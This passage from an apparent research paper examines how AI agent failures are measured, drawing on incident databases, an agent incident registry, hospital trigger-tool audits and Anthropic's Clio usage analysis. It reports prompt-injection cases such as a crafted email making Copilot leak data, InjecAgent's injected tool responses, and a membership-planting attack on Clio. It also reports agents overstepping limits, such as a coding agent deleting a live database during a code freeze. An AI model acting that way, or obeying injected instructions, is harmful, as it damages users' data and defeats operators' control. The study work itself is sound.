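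The records come from one operator and cover one system. Claude helped to build the system, write the incident reports and draft the paper. The tests did poorly in these records partly because any failure they caught at once never entered the collection. Failures still unnoticed in June are also missing. The system had run only since early March, so no failure in the collection could have stayed hidden for much more than three months.

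Large AI companies have also been slow to discover what their agents did. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found only on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its agents had probably carried out the attack.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The earliest of these evaluations took place in April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so the public learned of it at least three months later.

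Digital Trends cites an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents behaved problematically. Some of these were ordinary internal security tests, so the total is not a count of failures in real use. Companies have not disclosed many of the cases, and they announced most of the known ones weeks or months after the first report of the behaviour.

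Manifold Security, which sells security for AI agents, has tried to measure how long disclosure takes. As of 30 October 2026, its ledger held 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives a median of 70 days between the agent's first action and the company's disclosure.

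Those 70 days include any time the company spent investigating, fixing the problem and deciding what to publish, as well as the time before anyone noticed it. But the median is probably too short, because the ledger misses recent incidents that were disclosed slowly. It covers incidents up to September 2026, and one that began on 1 September could appear only if the company disclosed it within 59 days. The ledger also omits incidents that companies never disclose. Manifold has a commercial interest in the subject.

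The ledger also shows that late disclosures may contain little detail. Only 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and only 12% with the exact model and version. Without the version, researchers can't check whether a laboratory test of the same agent would have predicted the failure.

### How hospitals measure what staff do not report

Medicine has a way to measure how many failures go unreported. Hospitals ask staff to report adverse events, which are injuries caused by care rather than by the patient's illness. Researchers then review patient records independently and check how many of the events they find were also reported.

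The Global Trigger Tool is a common method. Reviewers search a random sample of records for clues, called triggers, such as an abnormal laboratory value or a blood transfusion. The tool has 47 to 55 triggers, according to *Evaluation of Global trigger tool as a medication safety tool*. When reviewers find one, they examine the record more closely to decide whether an adverse event took place. Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues reviewed 20 random records a month this way for four years at a 650-bed hospital in Sweden (*Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*, 2014).

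Voluntary reports catch few of the adverse events that trigger-based review finds. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 review by Hibbert and colleagues that put the share at about 4%. *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records* calls underreporting "endemic" and gives a range of 2 to 8%.

Record review also misses events. Reviewers agree with each other only moderately after correction for chance, and *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* warns that one method may miss an event that another finds. The true share of events that staff report could therefore be lower than 4%, and estimating how many events both methods missed requires another technique, such as capture-recapture.

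The shop could audit its refund agent in much the same way. It would draw traces at random, including those with no complaint and no error. Useful triggers might be a success message without a completed payment, two payments for one order, a customer who corrects the agent, or a customer who comes back within a week. A clerk would then compare each flagged trace with the order and payment records. To catch wrong prices, at least one trigger has to use data from outside the trace, such as a refund that differs from the price in the original order.

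The randomly sampled part of the study by Yang and colleagues is close to such an audit. One researcher annotated the sampled reports, whether or not the user had objected, and another verified the annotations. But they checked the agents' statements against the session's records, so they would have missed any error that left no evidence there.

Sample size is a bigger problem for the shop than for a hospital. By Hibbert's estimate, 30 to 35% of hospital admissions involve an adverse event, so a hospital that reviews 20 records a month should find six or seven. If 1% of refunds go wrong, the shop would find about one failure every five months by reviewing 20 traces a month. It would need to review about 1,000 traces to find ten failures, and its estimate of the failure rate would still range from roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. The shop could save effort by reading a large share of the suspicious traces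 and a small share of the rest, as long as it corrects for the different sampling rates when it estimates the overall failure rate.

With that estimate, the shop could work out what share of wrong refunds its customers report. If the audit implies 100 wrong refunds in a month and four customers complained, that share is 4%. The shop should calculate it separately for refunds that were too small and those that were too large, since a customer who was refunded too much has little reason to complain.

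## How public incident records are selected

When a customer complains to a shop about her $30 refund, researchers elsewhere learn of the failure only if it enters a public record. Most general collections of AI failures start from news coverage, so a failure usually has to interest a journalist before these collections include it.

### From news story to record

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from anyone, and its editors decide whether each one describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets five conditions: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or near harm, and at least one source that supports the essential facts. The harm can be minor. An unjustified account suspension can qualify, so the customer's $18 loss might too. But the editors would need a public source,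 and the least preferred kind they accept is a firsthand post on social media. The customer would have to know that an AI agent had handled her refund and write such a post.

Editors normally leave out errors that nobody acted on, routine downtime, and security demonstrations that harmed no one. Near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A mistaken $4,800 refund may qualify if a clerk happens to notice and cancel it, but usually not if the agent's own built-in check stops the payment. A perturbation test would count that check as a success, but the database would have no record of it.

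Editors also file a study as an "issue" rather than an incident if it reports a pattern without identifying individual events. An audit showing that 1% of the shop's refunds go wrong would probably be filed as an issue, even though researchers could learn far more about the failure rate from it than from any single incident.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. It is now open to everyone and collects controversies as well as incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,249 records in AIAAIC and 1,505 in the AI Incident Database in June 2026. Entries in both link to the media reports they are based on.

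The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an almost entirely automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps in use since November 2024. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them by event. The monitor retrieves the groups tagged with AI concepts, about 1,000 a day. A small language model reads a summary of each group and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated events. The models then classify each article as well, and the most common label among a group's articles becomes the event's label.

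The monitor collects articles on an event for only four days and is likely to record later ones as a separate event, so a failure that comes to light slowly could appear twice. A model writes each entry's title, summary and other details from three articles, chosen by how highly their outlets rank in each country. Any detail missing from those articles, such as which tool the agent called, will also be missing from the entry.

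The two hand-edited collections both rely on the news, but they overlap less than that might suggest. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared 20 AIAAIC incidents and 16 AI Incident Database incidents with "agent" in the title, and found only six in both. The standard capture-recapture estimate, which assumes independent samples, would be 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53 such incidents, of which the two collections together hold 30. The collections aren't independent, because a famous case tends to enter both and an obscure one neither, and this biases the estimate downward. Incidents that only one collection titles with the word "agent" bias it upward. The estimate could at best cover publicly reported incidents, so it leaves out the refunds that nobody wrote about.

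### Which failures make the news

Atherton and McGregor warn that their own database probably over-represents wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. It may under-represent harms inside private organisations or during routine administration, and a refund desk fits both descriptions. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, add that news-based collections favour sudden, dramatic harms over chronic and diffuse ones. For example, a company losing its database is more newsworthy than a thousand customers losing $18 each, even if the total losses are similar.

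Novel failures are probably also more likely to be reported and to get their own database record. The first agent to delete a company's data is news, but journalists may not cover the fiftieth. If they do cover a repeat, the database's editors may treat it as a "variant" of the earlier incident when the system, causes and harms are much the same. Atherton and McGregor allow a new incident record where merging would hide something important, but incident counts can still understate how often a familiar failure recurs.

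Someone must also be able to attribute the harm to the AI. The editors ask whether much the same harm would probably have happened without the system. This is easy to answer when a chatbot invents a court case, but hard when a refund is $18 short, because a clerk, a discount rule or a faulty price list could have caused the same error. Failures in long chains of software are therefore harder to record than failures in which someone sees a recognisable product do something strange.

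Self-driving car incidents get more news coverage than the average AI incident. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 565 news reports on 75 such incidents in the AI Incident Database, or about 7.5 per incident, compared with about 4.4 across the whole database. Even so, 57% of the months between July 2014 and February 2025 had no recorded self-driving incident, and reports lagged the events by 170 days on average. The researchers could compare the news with an independent record because California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions. They concluded that statistical models run on incident data cannot determine risk without expert judgement, even after corrections for delay, media attention and miles driven.

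### What companies tell investors

Public companies write their own reports to investors, so these might reveal incidents that the news misses. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026), a study in the journal *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, tested how many known AI incidents appear in them. The researchers took 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database and tried to match each one to a US-listed company. Of these, 398 named only individuals or generic actors such as scammers, 400 named organisations that the researchers couldn't identify with confidence, 243 involved private companies, and 41 involved foreign or delisted companies. The remaining 307 incidents were matched to 21 companies.

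For each incident, researchers searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports to the US securities regulator over the following 12 months. Only four incidents had a disclosure that identified the event. Three more had a disclosure of a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence, so seven of 307 incidents, or 2.3%, had a substantive disclosure. For 278 incidents, the company discussed the same kind of technology or harm in general terms, but the wording matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 of those. The reports contained nothing related to the other 22.

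The seven cases clustered around large financial effects and formal legal proceedings. Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million connected with Cruise, its self-driving business. The study detected no difference in disclosure between severe incidents (two of 42 disclosed) and limited ones (four of 215), but with numbers this small it could have detected only a very large difference.

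The share of incidents with no substantive disclosure stayed between 92.5% and 99.0% in every variant of the analysis. The researchers also read all the relevant reports for 40 of the 300 remaining incidents and found no disclosure that their search had missed. Because they checked only 40, the search could still have missed about 20 disclosures among the 300, which would raise the disclosure rate to about 9%. They did not search earnings calls, company blogs or press releases outside the filings, and they stress that a missing disclosure does not necessarily break any rule. US companies must report material cybersecurity incidents, but they had no equivalent duty for AI incidents in the period studied.

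These filings are therefore nearly useless for finding agent failures. Investors care about events that could move a share price, and a refund agent would have to fail on an enormous scale to do that. The sample also depends on which incidents the news had already covered. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents, and nobody knows how many incidents at companies with less news coverage never reached the database.

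### The Agent Incident Registry

Wang and colleagues found that incident reports seldom document what an agent needed approval for or how far its actions could reach. *The Agent Incident Registry* describes a catalogue built to fill that gap. Its team searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, researchers' disclosures, academic demonstrations, and press and court records, and found 602 candidates. After merging 115 duplicates, they had 487 records when they froze the collection on 5 September 2026. Each record has a retrievable source and a verbatim quotation that supports it. The team set aside another 52 leads that had no retrievable source.

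Adding security sources corrects some of the news bias but introduces another, because many of the new records describe weaknesses that a researcher found before they hurt anyone. The registry therefore separates realised harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrations. In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, which the registry counts as realised harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on it. The registry counts this as a demonstration because no source documents harm to a customer.

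How a case became public almost determines which of the two it is:

| Disclosure route | What it covers | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | An observed attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Safety failure | A failure that no attacker triggered | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure | A weakness in a product, usually reported to its vendor first | 199 | 2 (1%) |
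| Research demonstration | A weakness that researchers showed in a study | 86 | 3 (3%) |

Most of the analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. That figure is a share of published cases, so it doesn't show how often agents fail or how often their failures hurt somebody. If security researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations, the share would drop to 19% even if agents behaved exactly as before.

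A few prolific publishers lower the share of records that involve realised harm, which is 24% across all 336. One independent security research site, embracethered.com, is the first source for 75 of the records, and none of those involved realised harm. Without them, the share is 31%. Without the ten largest source sites, it is 67 of 166, or 40%. There is no reason to think that the remaining publishers are more representative, so neither figure corrects the 24%. The usual 95% confidence interval for the 24% is 20 to 29%, but it treats the records as independent. Resampling whole sites instead of single records widens it to between 15 and 38%. Both intervals describe uncertainty within this collection and cannot account for failures that nobody published.

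The same problem affects what seems to be the registry's most striking result, that realised harm rises with the autonomy the agent showed in the event. The figure is 8% for assistants and for copilots that need approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. An assistant acts within a user's request, as Copilot did with the crafted email. The Replit agent was semi-autonomous because it ran several damaging commands without approval, but within a task the user had given it. A fully autonomous system, such as a bot that chooses and publishes its own posts, acts with no human check at the time.

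The mix of disclosure routes changes with autonomy. The table below rearranges the registry's published counts. Field events are records from two of the routes, in-the-wild attacks and safety failures.

| Autonomy shown in the event | Records | Field events | Realised harm, all records | Realised harm, field events only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) | 6 of 7 |
| Approval-gated copilot | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 2 of 2 |
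| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 52 (31%) | 40 (24%) | 40 of 52 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 (56%) | 32 (54%) | 30 of 33 |

The share of records with realised harm closely follows the share that are field events. Among field events alone, most records at every level of autonomy involve harm, and the share no longer rises steadily with autonomy. Records about assistants show little harm because most come from researchers who reported weaknesses. The registry's team recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if every level had the same mix of routes, and got 42, 41, 34 and 45%. The 41% figure rests on only three field events.

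Autonomy may still contribute to harm. A mistake without an attacker tends to become public because it harmed someone, so the harm partly determines the disclosure route. Comparing agents whose incidents were disclosed by the same route can therefore hide a real effect of autonomy as well as remove a false one. To settle the question, researchers would need matched agents with different levels of autonomy and a count of their runs, and the registry has neither.

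The records also contain little information about safeguards. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources have no information on whether a safeguard held, failed or existed at all. Companies seldom announce that a permission limit worked, so a researcher who counted the failed safeguards in the remaining 97 records would be counting mostly those that were newsworthy. The extent of the agent's tool access is unknown for all 487 records.

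The registry team declares a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents. This could influence which cases they looked for and how they labelled them. One curator made or settled the original labels. A second person checked every record but could see those labels, so the team could not measure how often two people would agree independently. The team plans a correction process independent of the employer, but it was not running when they froze the data.

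### Why rising counts do not show rising risk

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, which draws on Stanford's *AI Index* for 2026. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that such a rise cannot be interpreted without a denominator. The cause could be more failures, better reporting, better detection or wider deployment, and each calls for a different policy.

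The change between the two years is the product of the changes in exposure, rate of harm and visibility:

$$\frac{N_{2025}}{N_{2024}} = \frac{E_{2025}}{E_{2024}} \times \frac{r_{2025}}{r_{2024}} \times \frac{V_{2025}}{V_{2024}}$$

Here *N* is the count, *E* the exposure, *r* the rate of harm per exposure and *V* the visibility. The left side is 1.55. Assuming visibility stayed the same, the rate of harm fell by 22% if use of AI systems doubled, but rose by 24% if use grew by only 25%.

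Santoro treats autonomous vehicles as an exception, because regulators know the miles driven as well as the crashes. In other fields, even the choice of unit is disputed. In a hospital, the denominator could be the number of AI model outputs, clinical decisions informed by a model, or patient visits during which a model was running. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the same ten injuries would give very different rates depending on the denominator. The shop with the refund desk has the same choice between model calls, refunds and customers, but it can count all three.

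The number of organisations that use a system doesn't show how often they use it. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many individual hiring decisions AI shapes. Public figures on how many companies have adopted agents have the same limitation.

Mengesha and colleagues offer a partial solution. If visibility is low but stable, it cancels in the equation above, and an analyst who can estimate the growth in exposure can work out whether the rate of harm rose or fell. This is a good reason to prefer trends to levels, but their own example shows how easily the assumption of stable visibility can fail. They asked how many conversations with US users seeking support involved a chatbot encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicide or self-harm. The AI Incident Database held two matching incidents for 2024, with one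 case each. For 2025 it held 12, which together covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

Three of those 12 were composite accounts, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The other nine described individual people or safety tests. Much of the apparent sharp rise may therefore reflect a change in what companies and professional bodies chose to disclose. When the top of an estimate's plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom, Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no answer, and they treat that as a finding.

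The counts also change for technical reasons. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that the AI Incident Database keeps adding incidents to past years, so the 2025 total is not final. The OECD switched its monitor from older machine-learning methods to language models in November 2024 and has been relabelling earlier entries since then. Until it finishes, comparisons across that date partly reflect the change of method. The OECD's methodology page gives the monitor's daily yield as about 10 entries in one place and 30 in another. The monthly totals in the Stanford report, which average above 300 and peak at 435, fit the lower figure better, unless those totals leave out hazards.

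The OECD is more careful with its incident monitor's numbers than some of the people who quote them. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and reports which themes gained or lost share of coverage. The data can support that claim because it is about the media.

### What incident records can establish

A single well-documented record is enough to show that a failure mechanism exists. If an agent deleted a production database despite repeated instructions not to change anything, then agents can do that, however many other runs went well. The record's reliability depends on its source, because a quotation proves only that somebody made an allegation, not that every detail is true. Of the registry's 487 records, 30 have only medium confidence because they rely on secondary reports.

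Incomplete collections of incidents can still give a good list of failure types. Wang and colleagues derived 12 types of failure between people and agents from 695 incidents in AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. To see what their search had missed, they sampled 280 of the records it had left out and found 23 relevant incidents, which implies that it missed more than 200 in total. A count based on their collection would therefore be well short. But all 23 fitted the existing 12 types, so the omissions barely affected the list. The list could still lack types of failure that never reach the news.

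Records can also show what a test leaves out. The registry's team tried this on InjecAgent, which tests whether agents obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in their data. Its 1,054 cases combine 17 tools with 62 attacks, and in every case the malicious instruction arrives in a tool's response. For the refund agent, a lookup tool could return a customer's message that tells the agent to send the money to another account.

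The team matched each of InjecAgent's tools to the most similar of the registry's 12 attack surfaces, which are the kinds of system where failures occurred. This put 434 cases under enterprise assistants, 434 under browser agents and 186 under coding agents. The other nine surfaces, including memory stores and multi-agent systems, had none. These counts depend on the matching, because InjecAgent runs everything in one generic agent framework, and classifying the cases by that framework would put all 1,054 on a single surface.

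A second gap depends less on such choices. All of InjecAgent's cases need an attacker, while the registry holds 92 safety failures that had none. Not all 92 are comparable, because InjecAgent tests only generative AI. The agent itself acted in 82 of them, and the registry's breakdown implies that only 38 of those involved generative AI. The other 44 concern physical machines that run on other kinds of AI. But 34 of the 38 caused realised harm, so agents can do damage with no attacker present, through destructive commands or by publishing things that nobody asked them to publish.

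InjecAgent is designed to test attacks, so leaving out other failures is not a flaw, but a deployer would be wrong to treat a good score as evidence that an agent is safe in general. To cover those other failures, the registry's team suggests tests without malicious content that vary the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and its chances to recover. Perturbation tests such as Kraishan's, which introduce timeouts and wrong values, already do part of this.

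The 92 records can't be used to decide how much of a test suite such failures deserve. That depends on how often each mechanism occurs in use, and the registry's team warns against using its counts to set priorities. Comparing a test with the registry can reveal real gaps in the test, but a tested mechanism that is missing from the registry may be either rare or common but unnoticed. A tester who chose scenarios only from public records could easily leave out the order lookup that returns $30 for a $48 lamp, because a customer who never noticed the error had nothing to report.

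## How privacy-preserving usage analysis works and which failures it loses

An AI company's logs contain failures that no customer noticed and no journalist reported. Publishing the conversations would expose the people in them, so several companies have language models read the conversations, then publish only summaries and counts. The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. It protects users by withholding anything that only a few of them did, so it also tends to withhold rare failures, which affect only a few users.

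### From a conversation to a published cluster

The system described in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) starts with a sample of conversations and a list of questions, such as what task the user wants done. Ordinary software answers the simplest questions, such as how many messages a conversation has. A small, cheap language model reads each conversation and answers the rest. It is instructed to keep open-ended answers to two sentences at most and to leave out names, places and other identifying details.

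Clio then converts each open-ended answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that places answers with similar meanings close together. A standard algorithm, k-means, groups nearby answers into clusters. Clio drops any cluster that falls below either of its aggregation thresholds, a minimum number of conversations and a minimum number of accounts.

A larger model names and describes each remaining cluster after reading 50 random answers from inside it and the 50 most similar answers from outside. Finally, a model rates each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes any that could identify a person, an organisation or a small group. Analysts see the names, descriptions and sizes of the clusters that are left. For multiple-choice questions, Clio counts the answers instead of clustering them.

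Details of a failure can disappear as soon as the first model writes its answer. If Clio read the trace in which the agent refunded $30 for a $48 lamp, the answer might be that a customer asked for a refund on a damaged item and the agent issued it. That answer is accurate, but it doesn't mention that the refund was $18 short. To find such errors, an analyst has to ask about them directly, for example by asking whether the refund matched the item's price.

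### What the accuracy tests covered

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on conversations that Claude had written for the test, so they knew each one's correct topic. The main test used 19,476 of these conversations, in 15 languages and on 20 broad topics. Clio placed 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on another 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's reluctance to deal with such material, which probably also lowered the quality of the test conversations.

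In a manual check of 200 summaries of real conversations, 96% were accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. Agent runs are often long and have many steps, so their summaries may leave out more. In a separate check of 5,904 conversations, about 3% did not clearly belong in the cluster Clio had assigned them to.

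In the privacy tests, the automated auditor flagged private information in about 10% of raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. The auditor was 98% accurate on 1,237 examples, about half of which contained invented private details.

The published accuracy tests do not establish that Clio can count failures. The topics in the main synthetic test averaged nearly 1,000 conversations each, so the test does not show how Clio handles a category with 25. Recognising that a conversation is about financial planning is also much easier than judging whether an agent paid the right amount. Anthropic warns researchers not to cite the published accuracy figures for questions about how the model behaved or how the user felt, because the 2024 tests covered only topics.

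Sampling can also skew any rate an analyst calculates. For some analyses, Tamkin and colleagues sampled Claude's individual replies instead of whole conversations, which gives long conversations extra weight. Similarly, sampling by tool call favoured long coding jobs in Anthropic's API data.

### How 25 failures disappear

Suppose a failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations and an analyst samples 250,000 of them. The sample should contain about 25 cases. Anthropic's account of its method doesn't give the thresholds, but if a cluster needed at least 50 conversations, for example, 25 cases would be too few to form their own cluster. Fewer than one such sample in 100,000 would contain 50 or more cases by chance.

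Clio may drop the 25 cases. Anthropic also merges clusters that are too small to publish separately, so the cases could end up in a broad group about billing and payments, alongside several hundred conversations in which nothing went wrong. The analyst would then see the topic but no sign of the failure.

A failure with more than 50 cases can still be lost. Tamkin and colleagues base their cost estimate on clusters of about 100 conversations, so 60 wrong refunds could easily share a cluster with 40 correct ones. If the model describes the same error in several ways, k-means could also split the 60 cases into three clusters of 20, all too small to publish. Anthropic acknowledges that differences in wording can split a topic, and that two runs on the same data produce different clusters.

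A larger sample would help with some of these problems. Clio could process one million conversations for under $500 at 2024 prices, and that sample should contain about 100 cases. Agent traces would cost more because they are longer than the chats in that estimate, but cost is probably not the main obstacle.

Clio removes failures that affect only one account, however large the sample. All of the refund agent's traffic reaches the provider through the shop's account, so if a fault in the shop's order lookup caused 5,000 wrong refunds, Clio would still remove them. The same applies to any failure that depends on one deployer's tools or instructions, which is the kind a deployer's own perturbation tests look for. Anthropic's outside-research pilot left out API customers, so it would have missed these failures even without Clio's filter.

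A comparison with laboratory tests needs even finer detail, such as how often a particular model fails after a particular tool times out. But Anthropic also suppresses any overlap between clusters that contains too few users. If 600 failures fell evenly across five model versions and four tools, each of the 20 combinations would have 30 cases, and a minimum of 50 would remove all of them.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the clustering, and Anthropic recommends them for estimating how common something is. But the analyst has to know in advance which failure to ask about, and Clio still suppresses small categories. When failures are rare, false alarms can also outnumber real cases, as with detectors that search traces. A model that wrongly flags 1% of good conversations would add about 2,500 false cases to the 25 real ones.

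Clio works better for failures that are common within a topic. Tamkin and colleagues used it to find errors in the classifiers that Anthropic uses to flag conversations for possible misuse. In a sample of 500,000 conversations, they looked for clusters where the classifiers' flags disagreed with Claude's own rating of how concerning the conversations were. The classifiers often flagged requests for help with a CV and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Anthropic could find these failures in a deployed AI system without relying on complaints.

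That analysis was part of Anthropic's safety work, which uses a different version of Clio. This version has no aggregation thresholds, and a small number of authorised staff can link its results to individual accounts, as Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* also explains. Anthropic can therefore examine small groups of agent failures that outside researchers would never see. When Claude gained the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, staff ran Clio on a large sample of those sessions to look for unexpected harms. Anthropic's published account of those runs describes better safeguards and action against abusive accounts but gives no failure rates.

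### How a question can create failures

Clio can also report failures that never happened. In its guidance for the pilot's researchers, Anthropic warns about questions that require an answer for every conversation. If someone asks Claude to criticise a conversation in which it behaved well, Claude will find some fault, however small.

Suppose 1% of the 250,000 conversations went wrong, and the analyst asks of every conversation what the agent did wrong. Clio would collect 250,000 answers, of which 247,500 would describe trivial or imaginary problems. Clusters of those answers would easily pass the thresholds and appear in the published results, while a serious failure with 25 cases would fall short and be left out.

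The descriptions can also exaggerate. Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse as well, so the tool's instructions to the model slightly favour cluster names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Claude tends to err in the same direction. According to Anthropic, it may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". A cluster's name also tends to reflect its most worrying conversations, so a cluster named for incorrect refunds could consist mostly of refunds that a customer had only questioned.

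Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the original conversations to check the labels. It advises researchers to include an answer option such as "nothing notable", or to select the relevant conversations first with a separate classifier. It also strongly advises against using the size of an open-ended cluster to measure how often a behaviour occurs. Like public incident records, these clusters are more useful for suggesting which kinds of failure to look for.

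### The 2026 pilot with outside researchers

In February 2026, Anthropic began working with three outside groups with which it already had relationships: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. Each group wrote its own questions. Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations per group from April and May 2026, paid for the runs, and sent back the clusters and counts.

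| Group | Source of conversations | Subject | Share of clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | How people and Claude divide up work | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | How users feel and how Claude behaves | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code | How much time coding agents save | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The agreements let Anthropic review the work only for user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The groups could publish findings that Anthropic might not like. They had about 60 days to analyse the results, and Anthropic then asked them to correct parts of their description of its method.

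Anthropic's staff read every open-ended cluster before sharing it and had the final say on what to release. They shared most of what they found about misuse but redacted descriptions of how users had got around Claude's safeguards. This makes sense for security, but getting around a safeguard exposes a failure in it, so the released data probably understate such failures.

Oxford's figures in the table exclude one question, which Anthropic removed completely because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading clusters. Anthropic's own researchers revise their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They tuned their questions on WildChat's more casual chats instead, which probably helped METR least because it wanted to study coding agents.

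None of the three groups set out to measure how often agents fail. The Stanford group came closest by studying where collaboration between people and Claude breaks down. It found that friction was common but often useful, because a poor first attempt can show users that their request was unclear. Counting every case of friction as a failure would therefore overstate how often agents fail.

METR's study measured productivity by comparing Claude's estimates of how long tasks would have taken without AI with the time they actually took. Early results suggest that newer models save more time, but time savings do not show whether the finished code was correct. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic's announcement still described METR's write-up as unfinished.

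METR's design could still suit a study of failures. Its sample covered the weeks before and after the release of a new Claude model, and the same questions applied to both periods, so any consistent bias in Claude's judgements would largely cancel out when comparing them.

Anthropic also commissioned a privacy audit from specialists at Imperial College London. It gave them the clusters it planned to publish, a description of the risks it wanted to rule out, $1,000 in Claude credits and two weeks to identify users. They couldn't identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept distinctive phrases from the software.

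Anthropic does not consider this a privacy breach, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to remove distinctive phrases. Both changes would make failures harder to study. If each user contributed one conversation, raising the minimum from 50 to 200 would mean that a failure had to occur in about one in 1,250 conversations, instead of one in 5,000, to reach the minimum on average in a sample of 250,000. Removing distinctive phrases would make it harder to tell which software the failing agents were using.

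### The dispute over planted conversations

The Imperial team tried to identify users from the published results alone. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026, *CLIOPATRA*) studied what an outsider could learn by also planting conversations in the data that Clio analyses. They attacked a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. They added synthetic medical chats to real ones from WildChat and tried to work out each fictional patient's disease from the cluster descriptions.

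The attack extracted the disease from up to 65% of the target chats, and it was almost always right when it gave an answer. The highest rate came from a copy of Clio built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. Under the same conditions, the rate was 17% for a copy built on Claude models. In both cases, the attacker already knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and the copy analysed only about 1,000 chats.

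Larger samples gave much better protection. In the Claude copy, when the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack succeeded on 26% of targets with 1,000 chats, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. But in tests across four model families, the privacy auditor flagged none of the 163 clusters that had revealed a disease.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. It reveals the dates of a sample only after the study, so an attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing the dates or the research question. Those conversations would then have to be selected at random from a very large volume of traffic, form a cluster, and pass both automated and human review. A dishonest researcher could not easily help, because Anthropic's own staff run every study.

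Annamalai and colleagues reply that researchers and their acquaintances could learn the details of a study in advance, and that Anthropic's audit did not test this. They also point to reports that malicious actors already send AI services huge numbers of automated conversations. They argue that filters that depend on a language model's judgement will never be enough, and that only a formal guarantee can protect users. Kairouz also helped to develop Urania, a system that offers such a guarantee.

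The experiments are good evidence that several layers of filtering can fail together. They are weaker evidence about the pilot, which sampled 250,000 conversations per group from far more traffic, so an attacker interested in one person would also need that person's conversation to be in the sample. But the dispute affects failure research whichever side is right, because higher thresholds and formal guarantees both make small groups harder to see.

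### Differential privacy and the count of 25

The formal guarantee in question is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change a published result. Imagine two datasets that are identical except that one contains the lamp customer's conversation. A method *M* that uses randomness is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets *x* and *x′* and every set of possible results *E*,

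$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

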